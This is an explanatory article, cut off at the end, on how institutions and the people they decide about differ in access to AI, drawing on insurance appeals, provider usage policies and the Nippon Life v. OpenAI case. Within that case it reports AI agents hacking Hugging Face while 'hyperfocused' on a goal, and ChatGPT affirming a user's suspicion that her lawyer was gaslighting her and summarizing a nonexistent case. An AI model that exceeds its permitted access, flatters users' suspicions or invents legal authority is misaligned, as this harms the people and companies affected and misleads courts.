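# Unequal access to AI reasoning between institutions and the people they decide about

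## The disputes, the parties and the AI each side uses

An access gap in artificial intelligence (AI) is a difference between the two sides of a dispute in the AI they can use, the help it gives them, or the legal protection of that use. One side is an institution, meaning an insurer, public agency, company or other body that decides about a person or opposes them. The other is the affected person, meaning the patient, benefits claimant or litigant. Institutions were using software to score and sort people's cases well before the public had chatbots. Affected persons now use AI too, mostly consumer products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the press encourages them. In *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials*, Semuels (2026) wrote in TIME magazine that insurers are using AI to deny care and that patients can use it to fight back.

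### One patient and her insurer

Judith Sullivan, 76, was recovering from major surgery in a Connecticut nursing home in March 2023 when UnitedHealthcare told her it would stop paying for her stay because she was well enough to go home. She could not walk more than a few feet, even with help. UnitedHealthcare ran her Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. The government pays such insurers a monthly sum for each member, however much care the member needs, so a shorter stay saves the insurer money.

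According to KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, the insurer had a report on Sullivan from nH Predict, a tool that forecasts how long a patient will need care from the records of similar patients. The report came from naviHealth, which has the same corporate parent as the insurer. A naviHealth spokesman said the tool is used to plan discharges and plays no part in coverage decisions, and UnitedHealthcare said its medical directors or other clinicians make every final denial. Those clinicians work for the insurer and usually do not examine the patient. Neither the denial notice nor the nH Predict report mentioned Sullivan's surgical wound, which needed a new dressing every day, or her inability to climb the stairs to her front door.

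Sullivan's medical team agreed that she should stay, and KFF Health News does not mention her using any AI. She stayed another 18 days, which cost $10,406.36. She lost two appeals, then lost again before an administrative law judge at a hearing the insurer did not attend.

Today, a patient in her position could give the notice to a chatbot and within minutes have a draft appeal that pointed out the missing wound care. It is much less clear that the draft would have changed the result, because she lost even though her nurses knew about the wound without any AI.

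### Three kinds of dispute

KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes three points at which health insurers review care. Prior authorization is approval that the patient or doctor must obtain before treatment. Concurrent review takes place during treatment, as in Sullivan's case, and claims review takes place afterwards, when the insurer decides whether to pay and how much. A member of a private plan who gets a denial can appeal to the plan and then to an independent outside reviewer.

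Appeals run faster when a Medicare Advantage plan ends nursing care it already approved. The patient receives a written notice and can appeal to a Quality Improvement Organization, an outside reviewer under contract to Medicare. In RACmonitor's *The Healthcare and Payer System*, one patient's child says the family had to call by noon on the day before the last covered day, and a decision could take up to 72 hours. Livanta, one of these organizations, explains in its *Appeals FAQs* that the reviewer then asks the nursing home for the medical record. That probably limits how much a well-written letter can help, since much of the evidence is in notes the patient did not write. Patients who lose can make a second appeal, then go to an administrative law judge, the Medicare Appeals Council and finally federal court.

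Winning an appeal does not always end the dispute. Lipschutz (2026), in *Policymakers Must Address Premature Terminations of Coverage by Medicare Advantage Plans*, describes an 82-year-old woman with a broken leg and multiple sclerosis who appealed six terminations of coverage during one nursing-home stay. She spent an estimated 20 hours a week gathering records and calling the insurer and the reviewer. After the last denial, she gave up and left. Lipschutz works for an advocacy group that represents such patients, so the case is hardly typical, but it shows how much work an appeal can involve besides writing.

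In disputes over public benefits, a government agency decides whether a person qualifies for cash, food, disability or medical support, how much they get, and when the support stops. In the United States, the usual sequence is a written notice, a request for a hearing before an official who can change the decision, and then court review. Some programs add an internal reconsideration before the hearing. Government can also act as an insurer. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports on a federal trial of AI for preapproving several services in Medicare itself. According to KFF, technology companies run this trial under contract in six states.

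Unlike an appeal, a lawsuit can begin without an earlier decision. One party files a complaint, the other answers it or asks the judge to dismiss it, the two exchange evidence, and the case ends in a settlement or a judgment that the loser may appeal. The institution may be suing (a lender after a debt) or defending (an employer accused of discrimination). Many people sue or defend themselves without a lawyer. These self-represented litigants, whom US courts call "pro se," have taken up AI quickly. Shah and Levy, in *Pro Se Automation*, ran a detector of AI-written text over a random sample of 1,600 complaints from 2019 to 2026. The share it flagged rose from essentially zero before chatbots to more than 18% in 2026.

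### Predictive tools and language models

In these disputes, "AI" refers to two kinds of software. A predictive tool uses data or fixed rules to score, sort or forecast cases, and it produces a number or a category, such as 16 days of nursing care or a high risk of fraud. A language model is a general-purpose model that reads and writes text. Someone can give it a denial letter and an insurance policy and ask whether the denial is consistent with the policy.

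Insurers use both predictive and generative AI. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, cite a 2024 survey of large health insurers in which 37% reported using AI for prior authorization and 44% for deciding claims. They also reviewed vendors' products and found both types, most of them made for insurers or for hospitals and doctors. Some write recommendations and letters for the insurer. Hospitals can buy tools that identify the denials most likely to be overturned on appeal and then draft the letter, so a patient may have a well-equipped ally, though the hospital's main interest is in getting paid.

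The best-known denial tools, especially nH Predict, are predictive. Institutions build or buy these tools and often own the data behind them. UnitedHealth Group bought the company behind nH Predict, naviHealth, through its subsidiary Optum in 2020. A usage policy, the contract in which a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google sets out what people may do with its models, binds only those who use that provider's models. It doesn't govern a forecast of nursing-home days that an insurer runs on its own software, so loosening or tightening chatbot restrictions wouldn't change that forecast. Insurance and health law regulate it instead.

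When an insurer uses a language model from one of these providers to summarize a patient's file or write the denial letter, the provider's terms do apply, and it makes sense to ask whether they are looser than the terms that apply to the patient.

### What it takes to be better equipped

Providers offer their language models in three main ways. A consumer deployment is the app or website that anyone who accepts the standard terms can use. An enterprise deployment gives a company the same or a related model under contract, often connected to the company's files and running under its standing instructions. A government deployment does the same for public bodies, on separate terms. Two parties can therefore both use "Claude" or "ChatGPT" but be working with rather different systems.

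Model strength is the most obvious way the two sides' AI could differ, but it may be the smallest difference. Providers sell leading models to individuals by subscription as well as to companies, although free versions are often weaker or limit usage.

Data probably matters more. The nH Predict tool draws on millions of medical records, while a patient has one denial letter, one policy and whatever records the hospital releases. A patient who uploads those records may also lose some legal protection because, as KFF points out, the federal health privacy law covers insurers and health care providers but not the technology companies that receive the data.

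Building instructions into an AI tool can narrow the gap between institutions and the people they decide about. Stateline's *AI vs. AI* describes a free assistant from Counterforce Health, a North Carolina nonprofit. The assistant analyzes a patient's denial letter, searches the patient's policy and outside medical research, and drafts an appeal. With an ordinary chatbot, the patient would have to know to ask for each step.

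The people who check the AI's output also matter. Mathew Evins, a 68-year-old in Florida, learned 48 hours before back surgery that his insurer would not cover it. An appeal with his doctor failed, as did a letter drafted by a chatbot. He then turned to Sheer Health, a company that combines AI with human staff. He told Stateline that the company found a coding error in his medical records and dealt with the insurer, and that approval came about three weeks later. One case proves little, but the useful step here was finding the error in the file, and a letter based on the uncorrected file was unlikely to reveal it. On the insurers' side, Mello and colleagues worry that staff, who often lack clinical training and are short of time, struggle to catch errors in what the AI gives them.

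The last difference is what each side is permitted to do with AI. A provider's policy may allow a company to do what it forbids a consumer to do, or a model may refuse the consumer's request. US states also forbid providing legal services without a license, known as the unauthorized practice of law. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) argues that these rules may keep consumers from AI help that is technically available.

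### Repeat players and one-shotters

Institutions had the advantage in most of these disputes before either side had any AI. The standard explanation comes from Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), which divides the parties to legal disputes into "repeat players," who fight many similar cases and have little at stake in any one of them, and "one-shotters," who turn to the law only occasionally. A one-shotter's claim is either very large relative to their means or too small to be worth the cost of pursuing. Galanter's examples of one-shotters with claims against repeat players include the welfare client against the agency and the injury victim against the insurance company. He meant the two types as ends of a continuum. A welfare client, for instance, deals with the agency every month but can usually afford at most one attempt at litigation.

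Galanter listed nine advantages of the repeat player. It knows what is coming, so it writes the form contract and builds the record in advance. It has specialists, and each new case costs it little to start. It gets to know the officials. It has a reputation for toughness to keep up, which makes its threats believable. It can risk a total loss in some cases to get the best result over the whole series, while a person with everything at stake in one case has to avoid the worst outcome. The other four advantages concern the rules. A repeat player can lobby over them. It can settle the cases likely to set a bad precedent and fight the ones likely to set a good one. It can tell which rules will have real effects and which will be only symbolic, and it can spend what is needed to put the favorable ones into practice.

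The nursing-home disputes show some of this. UnitedHealthcare could skip Sullivan's hearing at little risk to itself. Ken Drost, an 87-year-old in Wisconsin whose case KFF Health News also covered, lost two appeals over a $2,624 bill. His insurer agreed to pay just as the hearing on his third appeal was about to begin. The insurer's reasons are unknown, but a repeat player that expects to lose has good reason to settle before a ruling. Galanter also suggested that the most successful repeat players may be those whose opponents give up. Lipschutz cites KFF figures showing that patients appealed only 11.5% of prior authorization denials in Medicare Advantage in 2024.

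Of the advantages on this list, a chatbot gives a one-shotter some expertise and much lower start-up costs. That may be enough to get an appeal filed that nobody would otherwise have written. It does not provide the advantages that come from handling thousands of cases. *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* (Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer, 1999) stresses that Galanter never claimed that the rich always win, and that he thought one-shotters could borrow many of the repeat player's advantages from a lawyer or organization that regularly handles similar cases. On that reasoning, a service that has dealt with thousands of denials gives a patient something that a general chatbot does not, even if both run on the same model.

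*A Classic at 25* (1999), a commentary on Galanter's article and the research it inspired, argues that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing is important in litigation, or even that the "haves" clearly come out ahead there. Galanter himself called the article speculative. Here, the article is best used as a list of other possible explanations for a loss, to consider before attributing it to AI.

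### Three claims and the evidence each needs

The complaint about unequal AI usually combines three claims: that institutions have better AI, that restrictions on consumer models are the reason, and that people lose disputes because of it. Institutions could have better AI for some other reason, and even if restrictions are the reason, the gap may not be causing people to lose disputes.

Adoption surveys cannot establish that institutions have better AI, because they only count how many insurers use something called AI. Mello and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how much insurers and providers use these tools or how well the tools work. The right test would give each side the same case, let it use the AI, data, instructions and staff it actually has, and compare the quality of the help. Comparing the two models alone would measure only part of that.

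To blame restrictions for the gap between the two sides, one has to show that a consumer model refuses a request, or answers it less fully, when an enterprise or government deployment would carry it out, and that the gap shrinks when the restriction is removed. One also has to rule out money and licensing law as explanations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Powered Tech Opens Potential for Affordable Legal Help* reports that venture capitalists are putting hundreds of millions of dollars into legal technology for Fortune 500 companies and large law firms. Licensing law would still apply if a provider rewrote its policy. Restrictions on consumer models cannot explain the gap when the institution uses a purely predictive tool such as nH Predict.

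The claim about outcomes is the hardest to test because it requires comparing similar cases with and without a given kind of AI help, ideally assigned at random. Much of the available evidence doesn't meet this standard. Shah and Levy found that the share of federal cases filed by people without lawyers grew from 11% to 17% between 2020 and 2025, and attributed the rise to AI. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that their data cannot prove the cause. More filings also don't necessarily mean more wins. *The New Pro Se* (2026), another study of federal complaints, found no improvement in win rates, and complaints that looked AI-written were more likely to be dismissed. But these complaints came disproportionately from first-time filers, who might have done badly without AI too.

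The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, summarizing a study of US litigation, reports that plaintiffs won 70% of the federal civil cases that went to judgment in 1985 and under 40% in recent decades. Much of any decline came before language models existed, so a low win rate today is not evidence that the AI plaintiffs use works poorly.

Equal AI might not produce equal results either. Curl and colleagues expect that when both sides of a lawsuit become more productive, each will do more work. They point to the digitization of evidence, which parties exploited to give their opponents more work instead of cutting costs. If they are right, a self-represented litigant could get a far better chatbot and be no more likely to win.

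## Comparing the rules that AI providers set for consumers, companies and governments

Suppose an insurer and a patient both use Claude, or both use ChatGPT. The usage policy alone may not show whether the provider lets the insurer do something that it forbids the patient to do, because a customer's contract may lift a ban in the policy. A comparison also has to cover any such exceptions, the settings a business customer can change, and the terms on which the provider releases its strongest models.

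The current policies are OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20; Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since November 12; and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*. OpenAI has had a single set of policies for all its products since October 2025. Anthropic's policy covers people who use its apps, businesses that build on its models, and customers who reach Claude through a cloud company. Anthropic has separate contract terms for individuals on its Free, Pro and Max plans and for companies. But the basic list of forbidden uses is the same for an insurer and a patient, so any difference in what they may do has to come from exceptions, settings, release terms, or rules that apply only to certain activities.

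A company that builds on a model can decide what its staff or customers see and use standing instructions to narrow what the model does, without needing an exception to the provider's usage policy. An insurer could tell the chatbot on its member website to answer questions about copayments but not appeals, and a patient might then get more help from an ordinary consumer app. Standing instructions don't override Anthropic's usage policy, which also binds the end users of products built on Claude and forbids bypassing the model's guardrails without Anthropic's authorization.

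Anthropic can authorize adjusted safeguards for customers who qualify for its Cyber Verification Program or its Life Sciences Verification Program. Neither program concerns insurance claims, benefits or lawsuits.

Requests that a provider's rules permit can also be blocked. Anthropic warns that its real-time safeguards may block requests that do not violate its policy. Testing is needed to find out how often models refuse institutions and how often they refuse the people those institutions decide about.

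### OpenAI's rule on licensed advice

Much of the public misunderstood the best-known restriction on consumers. OpenAI updated its usage policies on October 29, 2025, and the updated version prohibited giving "tailored advice that requires a license," such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. The Post Millennial reported that ChatGPT would no longer give health or legal advice, and the betting platform Kalshi posted the same claim on X. According to Techyes' *Chatgpt legal medical advice rumor*, OpenAI's head of health AI, Karan Singhal, replied that the claim was "not true" and that ChatGPT would continue to help people understand legal and health information. Singhal also said, correctly, that the language on legal and medical advice was not new. A printout of OpenAI's *Usage policies* from October 3 has the same clause.

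The press had treated a rule about what users may do as a description of what the software does. The law firm Baker Donelson told organizations that people could still ask the model for legal, medical and financial advice, and that the revisions were essentially an attempt to limit liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* also describes such disclaimers as a way for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to shift responsibility to users. Still, the old wording left some doubt about whether individuals could seek advice for themselves. A self-represented litigant who asked ChatGPT how to answer a debt lawsuit was arguably using it for the provision of tailored legal advice, with no lawyer involved.

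The wording now in force removes most of that doubt. It forbids building or offering AI tools that give others such advice, again unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. It also forbids users to suggest that the AI holds professional credentials. A patient who asks ChatGPT for help with her own appeal is not building a tool for others. OpenAI did not draw attention to the change. Its summary, *We're updating our Usage Policies*, mentions only clarified requirements for high-stakes uses.

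The restriction now applies to organizations that offer AI tools to individuals. Counterforce Health, the nonprofit whose free assistant drafts insurance appeals, is one such organization, and a legal aid group with a chatbot on its website would be another. If such a group built on an OpenAI model, and state licensing law treated its drafts as work for a professional, it would need a licensed person in the process. On Galanter's account, one-shotters gain from organizations like these, so the rule could still reduce the help individuals get, even though it no longer applies to them directly.

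### Human review of high-stakes decisions

Other rules restrict institutions more than individuals because they apply to whoever makes decisions about people. Anthropic's version is the most detailed. It covers Claude's recommendations in eleven areas, including credit, insurance, access to health care, and public benefits. In insurance, it applies to recommendations on pricing, claims, coverage, prior authorization and medical necessity. In public benefits, it applies to recommendations on eligibility and amount, including suspension and termination. A qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must meaningfully review it before the institution acts on it. The institution must also tell the affected person clearly that it used AI.

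Anthropic waives the review, where the law permits, when certain decisions go wholly in the person's favor. An insurer may let Claude pay a claim or approve care that a clinician has ordered, and an agency may let it grant or continue a benefit. A partial approval or a reduced amount doesn't qualify. If Judith Sullivan's insurer had used Claude to review her nursing-home stay, this rule would have allowed Claude to extend her coverage by itself, but ending it would have required a qualified reviewer.

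In 2025 Anthropic said its high-risk requirements applied only to outputs that consumers would see, not to dealings between businesses. An insurer whose staff read Claude's recommendation and then wrote to the patient themselves could have argued that the requirements did not apply. The 2026 text is broader and applies to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation, although Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the new policy as clarification.

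The requirements still leave institutions considerable freedom. They don't cover internal drafting, research or summaries that stop short of the final recommendation. If Claude summarizes a nursing-home record for an insurer's doctor but leaves out a wound that needs daily dressing, and the doctor then ends coverage, the insurer could say that the doctor made the decision and Claude recommended nothing. On that reading, the insurer doesn't have to check the summary or tell the patient that it used AI. The policy also excludes fixed rules and formulas that the model applies without judging the individual. An agency could use Claude to run a formula that cuts a disabled person's home-care hours, and the policy would not require anyone to look at the result.

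OpenAI forbids customers to automate high-stakes actions without human review in sensitive areas, including insurance, credit, legal and medical matters, and essential government services. Its policy does not require the reviewer to be qualified or the institution to tell the affected person about the AI. But it covers more kinds of action, including "submissions," so it also applies to individuals. A patient who had an AI agent file appeals that nobody had read would probably break the rule, but one who read each letter before sending it would not. OpenAI's guidance on ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on websites for its user, also rules out automated decisions in sensitive domains without human involvement.

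Google bars automated decisions that materially harm individual rights "without human supervision" in areas such as insurance, health care and social welfare. Supervision may require less than review, since a manager could claim to supervise a thousand automated denials without opening a single file. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers models offered to developers of health software, lists automated decisions about insurance and social welfare among its prohibitions, with no exception there for supervised decisions. However, the item appears in a list of misleading content, so it is unclear whether it covers automated denials that are not misleading.

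These rules protect patients and claimants only as far as providers can enforce them. Anthropic monitors how customers use its models, and it can warn, slow down or cut off an insurer that breaks the policy. It can see what the insurer asks Claude, but probably not how long a doctor spent reviewing the answer. Patients can't easily report a violation, because an insurer that discloses its use of AI doesn't have to name Claude or Anthropic. UnitedHealthcare already says that clinicians make every final denial, and an insurer with that arrangement could probably claim to meet all three providers' human-review rules without changing much.

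### Exceptions for governments and other customers

Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions to an agency's mission and legal powers in contracts with certain government customers, and it decides whether the remaining limits and safeguards are adequate. It announced a set of such exceptions when it made two Claude 3 models available to US intelligence agencies. These exceptions let selected agencies use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence where the law authorizes it, for instance to fight human trafficking, expose secret influence or sabotage operations, and give early warning of military activity.

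Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* still forbids those agencies from using Claude for domestic surveillance, censorship, disinformation, malicious hacking, or the design or use of weapons. When choosing agencies, Anthropic considers their legal authority, safeguards against misuse and mistakes, willingness to keep talking to the company, and degree of independent and democratic oversight. As of December 2025, the exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, one of the lower tiers in Anthropic's system for matching safeguards to a model's dangers.

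Anthropic changed the models as well as the contract for Claude Gov. It built the models for US national security agencies, and only people who work in classified environments can use them. Anthropic says they "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and better understand intelligence and defense documents. This is a clear published case of a provider giving institutions a model that refuses less on classified material than the one it sells to everyone else, and people who suspect a wider pattern can reasonably cite it. But Claude Gov and the intelligence exceptions are for national security work, and neither is evidence that a benefits office or an insurer gets a more compliant model for deciding cases.

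A benefits agency would be more likely to buy Claude for Government. Anthropic's *Public Sector FAQs* distinguish this product from the enterprise version by its federal security authorization and its features, and mention no looser rules on use. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) announces a 40% discount for federal, state and local governments, and says about 500 government organizations in the United States now use Claude. The uses it describes include clearing backlogs, handling forms and records, and modernizing old code.

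OpenAI has a broader power to make exceptions. It can exempt specific partners, not only governments, from some of its restrictions case by case. An insurer could in principle have such an exemption, although OpenAI's only example is national security, intelligence and law enforcement, which need its approval anyway. Its November update also left in force any express permissions already in customers' contracts.

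Outsiders can seldom check what those contracts contain. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that the news site The Intercept sued to obtain. The lack of a published exception for insurance or benefits is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

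The provider decides how far to relax its rules in these exceptions, but in 2026 the Pentagon insisted on deciding for itself. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, it demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that kill without human control. Under an "any lawful use" term, the provider's policy places no limits on the government beyond those set by statutes, regulations and courts.

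On February 27, 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security (ConductAtlas, *Change record*). Anthropic challenged the designation in court, with mixed results. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Judge Rita F. Lin ruled for the company on August 27. She permanently blocked the measures at issue in that case, including the risk label and an order to federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic. Under the ruling, the Pentagon could still reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else.

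A month later the Pentagon won in a different court, as *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Federal Times, 2026) reported on September 25. Two of the three judges found the immediate blacklisting lawful under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The February designation had rested on another statute, which helps explain how both rulings can stand.

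Anthropic asked the appeals court on October 13 to reconsider. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. On November 20, Morse thought the full court would likely rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion from military contracts remains in place for now.

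Civilian agencies, including those that pay benefits, buy AI under different terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, has written a standard clause for AI purchases that took effect on October 19, 2026. The law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, says the clause overrides any conflicting contractor terms of service or other policies. This override could matter a great deal if the clause gave agencies the right to use AI for any lawful purpose.

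*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) mentions no such right. According to Will, the government may test the model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend its use at any time. The contractor must report within seven days any material change that weakens the model's guardrails or makes its outputs more biased or less truthful. It is unclear whether an agency could use the clause to set aside Anthropic's requirement of qualified review before a benefit is cut. The terms may change, because GSA has yet to put them through formal rulemaking with public comment. The clause generally excludes AI that contractors use only internally, so it probably wouldn't cover the software a private insurer uses to review its own members' care.

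Anthropic still works with civilian government agencies despite its dispute with the Pentagon. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes the company's relations with officials outside the Pentagon as apparently solid.

In this dispute, the providers' restrictions help benefits claimants. If a benefits agency could insist on any lawful use, it would no longer have to follow a provider's rule on human review, and claimants would have only the protection the law gives. This would change little where the law already requires a human decision. Elsewhere, claimants would lose a safeguard, although only the provider can enforce it.

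### Early access to the strongest models

An institution can also have better AI because it gets a model sooner. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, saying that the model's hacking ability was a leap over earlier models. It gave those organizations access so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws. On June 9, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

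For about two months, selected organizations could use a class of model that individuals could not buy. The known benefits are in computer security. Anthropic reports that one federal security team took about two days to find and patch a vulnerability with Claude Mythos. The vulnerability would have let an attacker take over a critical system, and human testers had missed it the month before.

None of this shows that an insurer or benefits agency used Mythos to decide cases, and skill at breaking into computers doesn't help much with a dispute over nursing care. The gap would matter more if a provider held back a model that was much better at reading long medical or legal files. To check for such a gap in a particular dispute, one would need to find out which models were on general sale on the date of the decision and during the time allowed for an appeal, because a nursing-home patient who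 has to appeal by noon the next day can't use a model that reaches the public two months later.

### A worked comparison

The table compares three parties under one provider's rules, the Anthropic policy in force since November 12, 2026. The insurer uses an enterprise deployment of Claude to help decide whether to keep paying for a nursing-home stay. A state agency uses Claude for Government to review a disability benefit. The patient uses the consumer app to appeal the insurer's denial. "Conditional" means the policy allows the use only with certain safeguards, and "unknown" means the answer isn't clear from the public documents.

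Anthropic lets anyone use Claude for general information, or for help in understanding a decision a qualified person has already given them. But it treats advice on a person's legal rights, and legal documents prepared for that person to sign or file, as high-risk recommendations that need qualified review. The policy makes no express exception for people who ask about their own case. It requires review before anyone delivers the advice to an individual who might rely on it, which makes most sense for a business that advises others. Anthropic probably means the requirement to apply only to advising others, but it hasn't stated this, whereas OpenAI has in its rule on licensed advice. It is also unclear whether a patient's letter to an insurer counts as a legal document.

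| | Insurer reviewing a nursing-home stay | Agency reviewing a disability benefit | Patient appealing the denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permitted** | Summarize the file for staff. Approve in full, without human review, care that a clinician ordered, where the law allows. | Continue the benefit without human review, where the law allows. Apply a fixed formula that leaves Claude no judgment about the person. | Ask what the denial means, how the treatment works and what the law says. |
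| **Conditional** | Act on Claude's recommendation to deny or shorten the stay, if a qualified person reviews it and the insurer tells the patient that it used AI. | Act on Claude's recommendation to reduce, suspend or end the benefit, on the same two conditions. | Get an appeal from a service built on Claude. If the appeal counts as a legal document, a qualified person must review it first. |
| **Forbidden** | Deny coverage on Claude's recommendation with no qualified review. | End the benefit on Claude's recommendation with no qualified review. Have Claude suggest whom to investigate for a crime. | Fabricate records to support the appeal. |
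| **Unknown** | How carefully the reviewer reads the file, and what standing instructions the insurer gives Claude. | Whether the agency's contract changes the usual restrictions. | Whether tailored advice on her own case needs a qualified reviewer, and how fully Claude will answer. |

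## Checking the legal limits on AI help for individuals

Two bodies of US law can weaken the help people get from AI with their own cases, even where the provider allows such questions. Licensing law controls who may give legal help and could lead providers to make their models refuse. Confidentiality rules in litigation determine whether an opponent can read a person's conversations with a chatbot and which documents that person may share with it.

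### Unauthorized practice of law

Every US jurisdiction bans the unauthorized practice of law. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) gives the usual reasons, which are to protect the public from incompetent advice and to preserve the integrity of the legal system. People may do legal work for themselves, so a self-represented litigant can write her own motion. An unlicensed friend who wrote it for her would break the law, as *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) explains.

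The legal limits on AI help depend largely on the difference between legal information and legal advice. A court website that gives the deadline for answering a lawsuit provides information. A neighbor who reads a woman's settlement agreement and tells her how to get out of it gives advice. The form books litigants have long used give every reader the same text, but a chatbot applies the law to the facts its user types in. Courts have not yet decided whether that makes its answers legal advice, or who would be responsible if it does.

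### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

One of the first cases to raise the question began with a disability claim by Graciela Dela Torre, an Illinois resident who had carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America approved long-term disability benefits for her in August 2019 but stopped paying in November 2021 because it had decided she was no longer disabled under the policy. She sued through a lawyer, and they settled in January 2024. The insurer paid her, she gave up all further claims, and the court dismissed the case "with prejudice," meaning she could not bring it again.

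Nippon Life's complaint against OpenAI (2026) gives one side's account of what happened next. A year after settling, Dela Torre told her lawyer that she wanted to reopen the case, and he replied that she couldn't. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT, asked whether he was gaslighting her, and got the answer that he was. She fired her lawyers and had ChatGPT draft a motion to reopen the case on the grounds that her lawyer had pressured her into signing a blank signature page and that she had not known some of the settlement's terms.

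The judge denied the motion about three weeks after she filed it, finding that she had simply changed her mind. By then she was filing many other papers in the closed case, including 21 motions. She also started a second lawsuit, against two other companies, and added Nippon Life to it in March 2025. Over the following year she filed 44 motions, demands and similar papers in that lawsuit. The insurer alleges that she used ChatGPT's help for all of them. One of her filings cited *Carr v. Gateway* as a 2013 decision by a federal court in South Carolina, but the court never issued it. When asked about the decision, ChatGPT generated a claim to know it and a summary of it.

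Nippon Life sued OpenAI on March 4, 2026, accusing it of interfering with the settlement contract, helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process, and practicing law without a license. It seeks $300,000 for its legal costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and a court order barring OpenAI from helping Dela Torre and from practicing law in Illinois. The order would matter far more to other people than the money would. Providers might respond by making their models refuse legal questions from the public, while the insurer's licensed lawyers could probably keep using the same models.

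OpenAI's usage policy already had a clause prohibiting tailored legal advice at the beginning of October 2025. This weakens the complaint, because Nippon Life says that OpenAI did not prohibit such advice until October 29 and treats the delay as evidence of complicity.

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in May. According to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, the company argued that ChatGPT is "not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill. It said that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and use ChatGPT as a tool, and that the judge in her own cases should decide whether her arguments were proper. It also called ChatGPT a research aid that advances access to justice. Kalish thinks OpenAI is trying to have it both ways by praising the model's legal help while describing it as a mere predictor of words. The two positions don't strictly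 contradict each other, since a form book also helps people without practicing law. However, ChatGPT differs from a form book in that it can read a lawyer's letter and tell the client not to trust him.

Nippon Life answered that it is suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a company is responsible for the tools it makes. It also cited legal scholars at Stanford, who found that AI agents behave in ways the law usually treats as signs of intent, such as persisting and adapting without human correction. OpenAI replied that persistence is not enough to show intent and that the AI must have desired the outcome. The insurer also pointed to OpenAI's own report on AI agents that hacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had described those agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal, which the insurer says is hard to reconcile with a machine that only predicts words.

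Even a clear ruling may not settle the licensing question. A 1917 Illinois law forbids corporations to provide legal services, and Kalish considers it the obvious law to use. Nippon Life relied instead on an older statute aimed at unlicensed individuals. If OpenAI wins because ChatGPT is not a person, another plaintiff could still sue under the 1917 law. The case was still pending on October 9, 2026.

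So far, the case has not taken legal help away from anyone, but it could do so by changing what providers build. Eran Kahana, a lawyer whom Pierga quotes, argues that the line between information and unauthorized practice depends on what a system "is built to refuse," and that OpenAI built no such refusals into ChatGPT. If courts agreed, a consumer model might refuse to draft a motion because of licensing law, even if the refusal looked like the provider's own choice.

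### New York's chatbot bill

New York legislators have proposed a Senate bill, S7263, that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. LegiScan tracks the bill under the title *Imposes liability for damages caused by a chatbot impersonating certain licensed professionals* (2025). In the Illinois case, by contrast, the user's opponent is suing over the chatbot's advice.

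The effect on self-represented litigants would depend on what counts as impersonation. A chatbot that claims to be an attorney is plainly impersonating one. A court might also find that a chatbot impersonates an attorney by doing a lawyer's work, such as drafting a motion, even if it calls itself an AI and so isn't impersonating anyone in the ordinary sense. If only false claims count, people would lose little useful help and gain a legal remedy when a chatbot misled them about its credentials. If doing a lawyer's work also counts, a provider could most easily avoid lawsuits by having its chatbot refuse to discuss anyone's case.

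The Senate amended the bill on May 26, 2026, and sent it to the Rules Committee on June 5. LegiScan listed no later action as of September. If lawmakers do not pass it before the 2025–2026 session ends, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Privilege and work product

Dela Torre may also have given up some legal protection for her lawyer's letter when she uploaded it to ChatGPT. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Two protections limit what each side can get.

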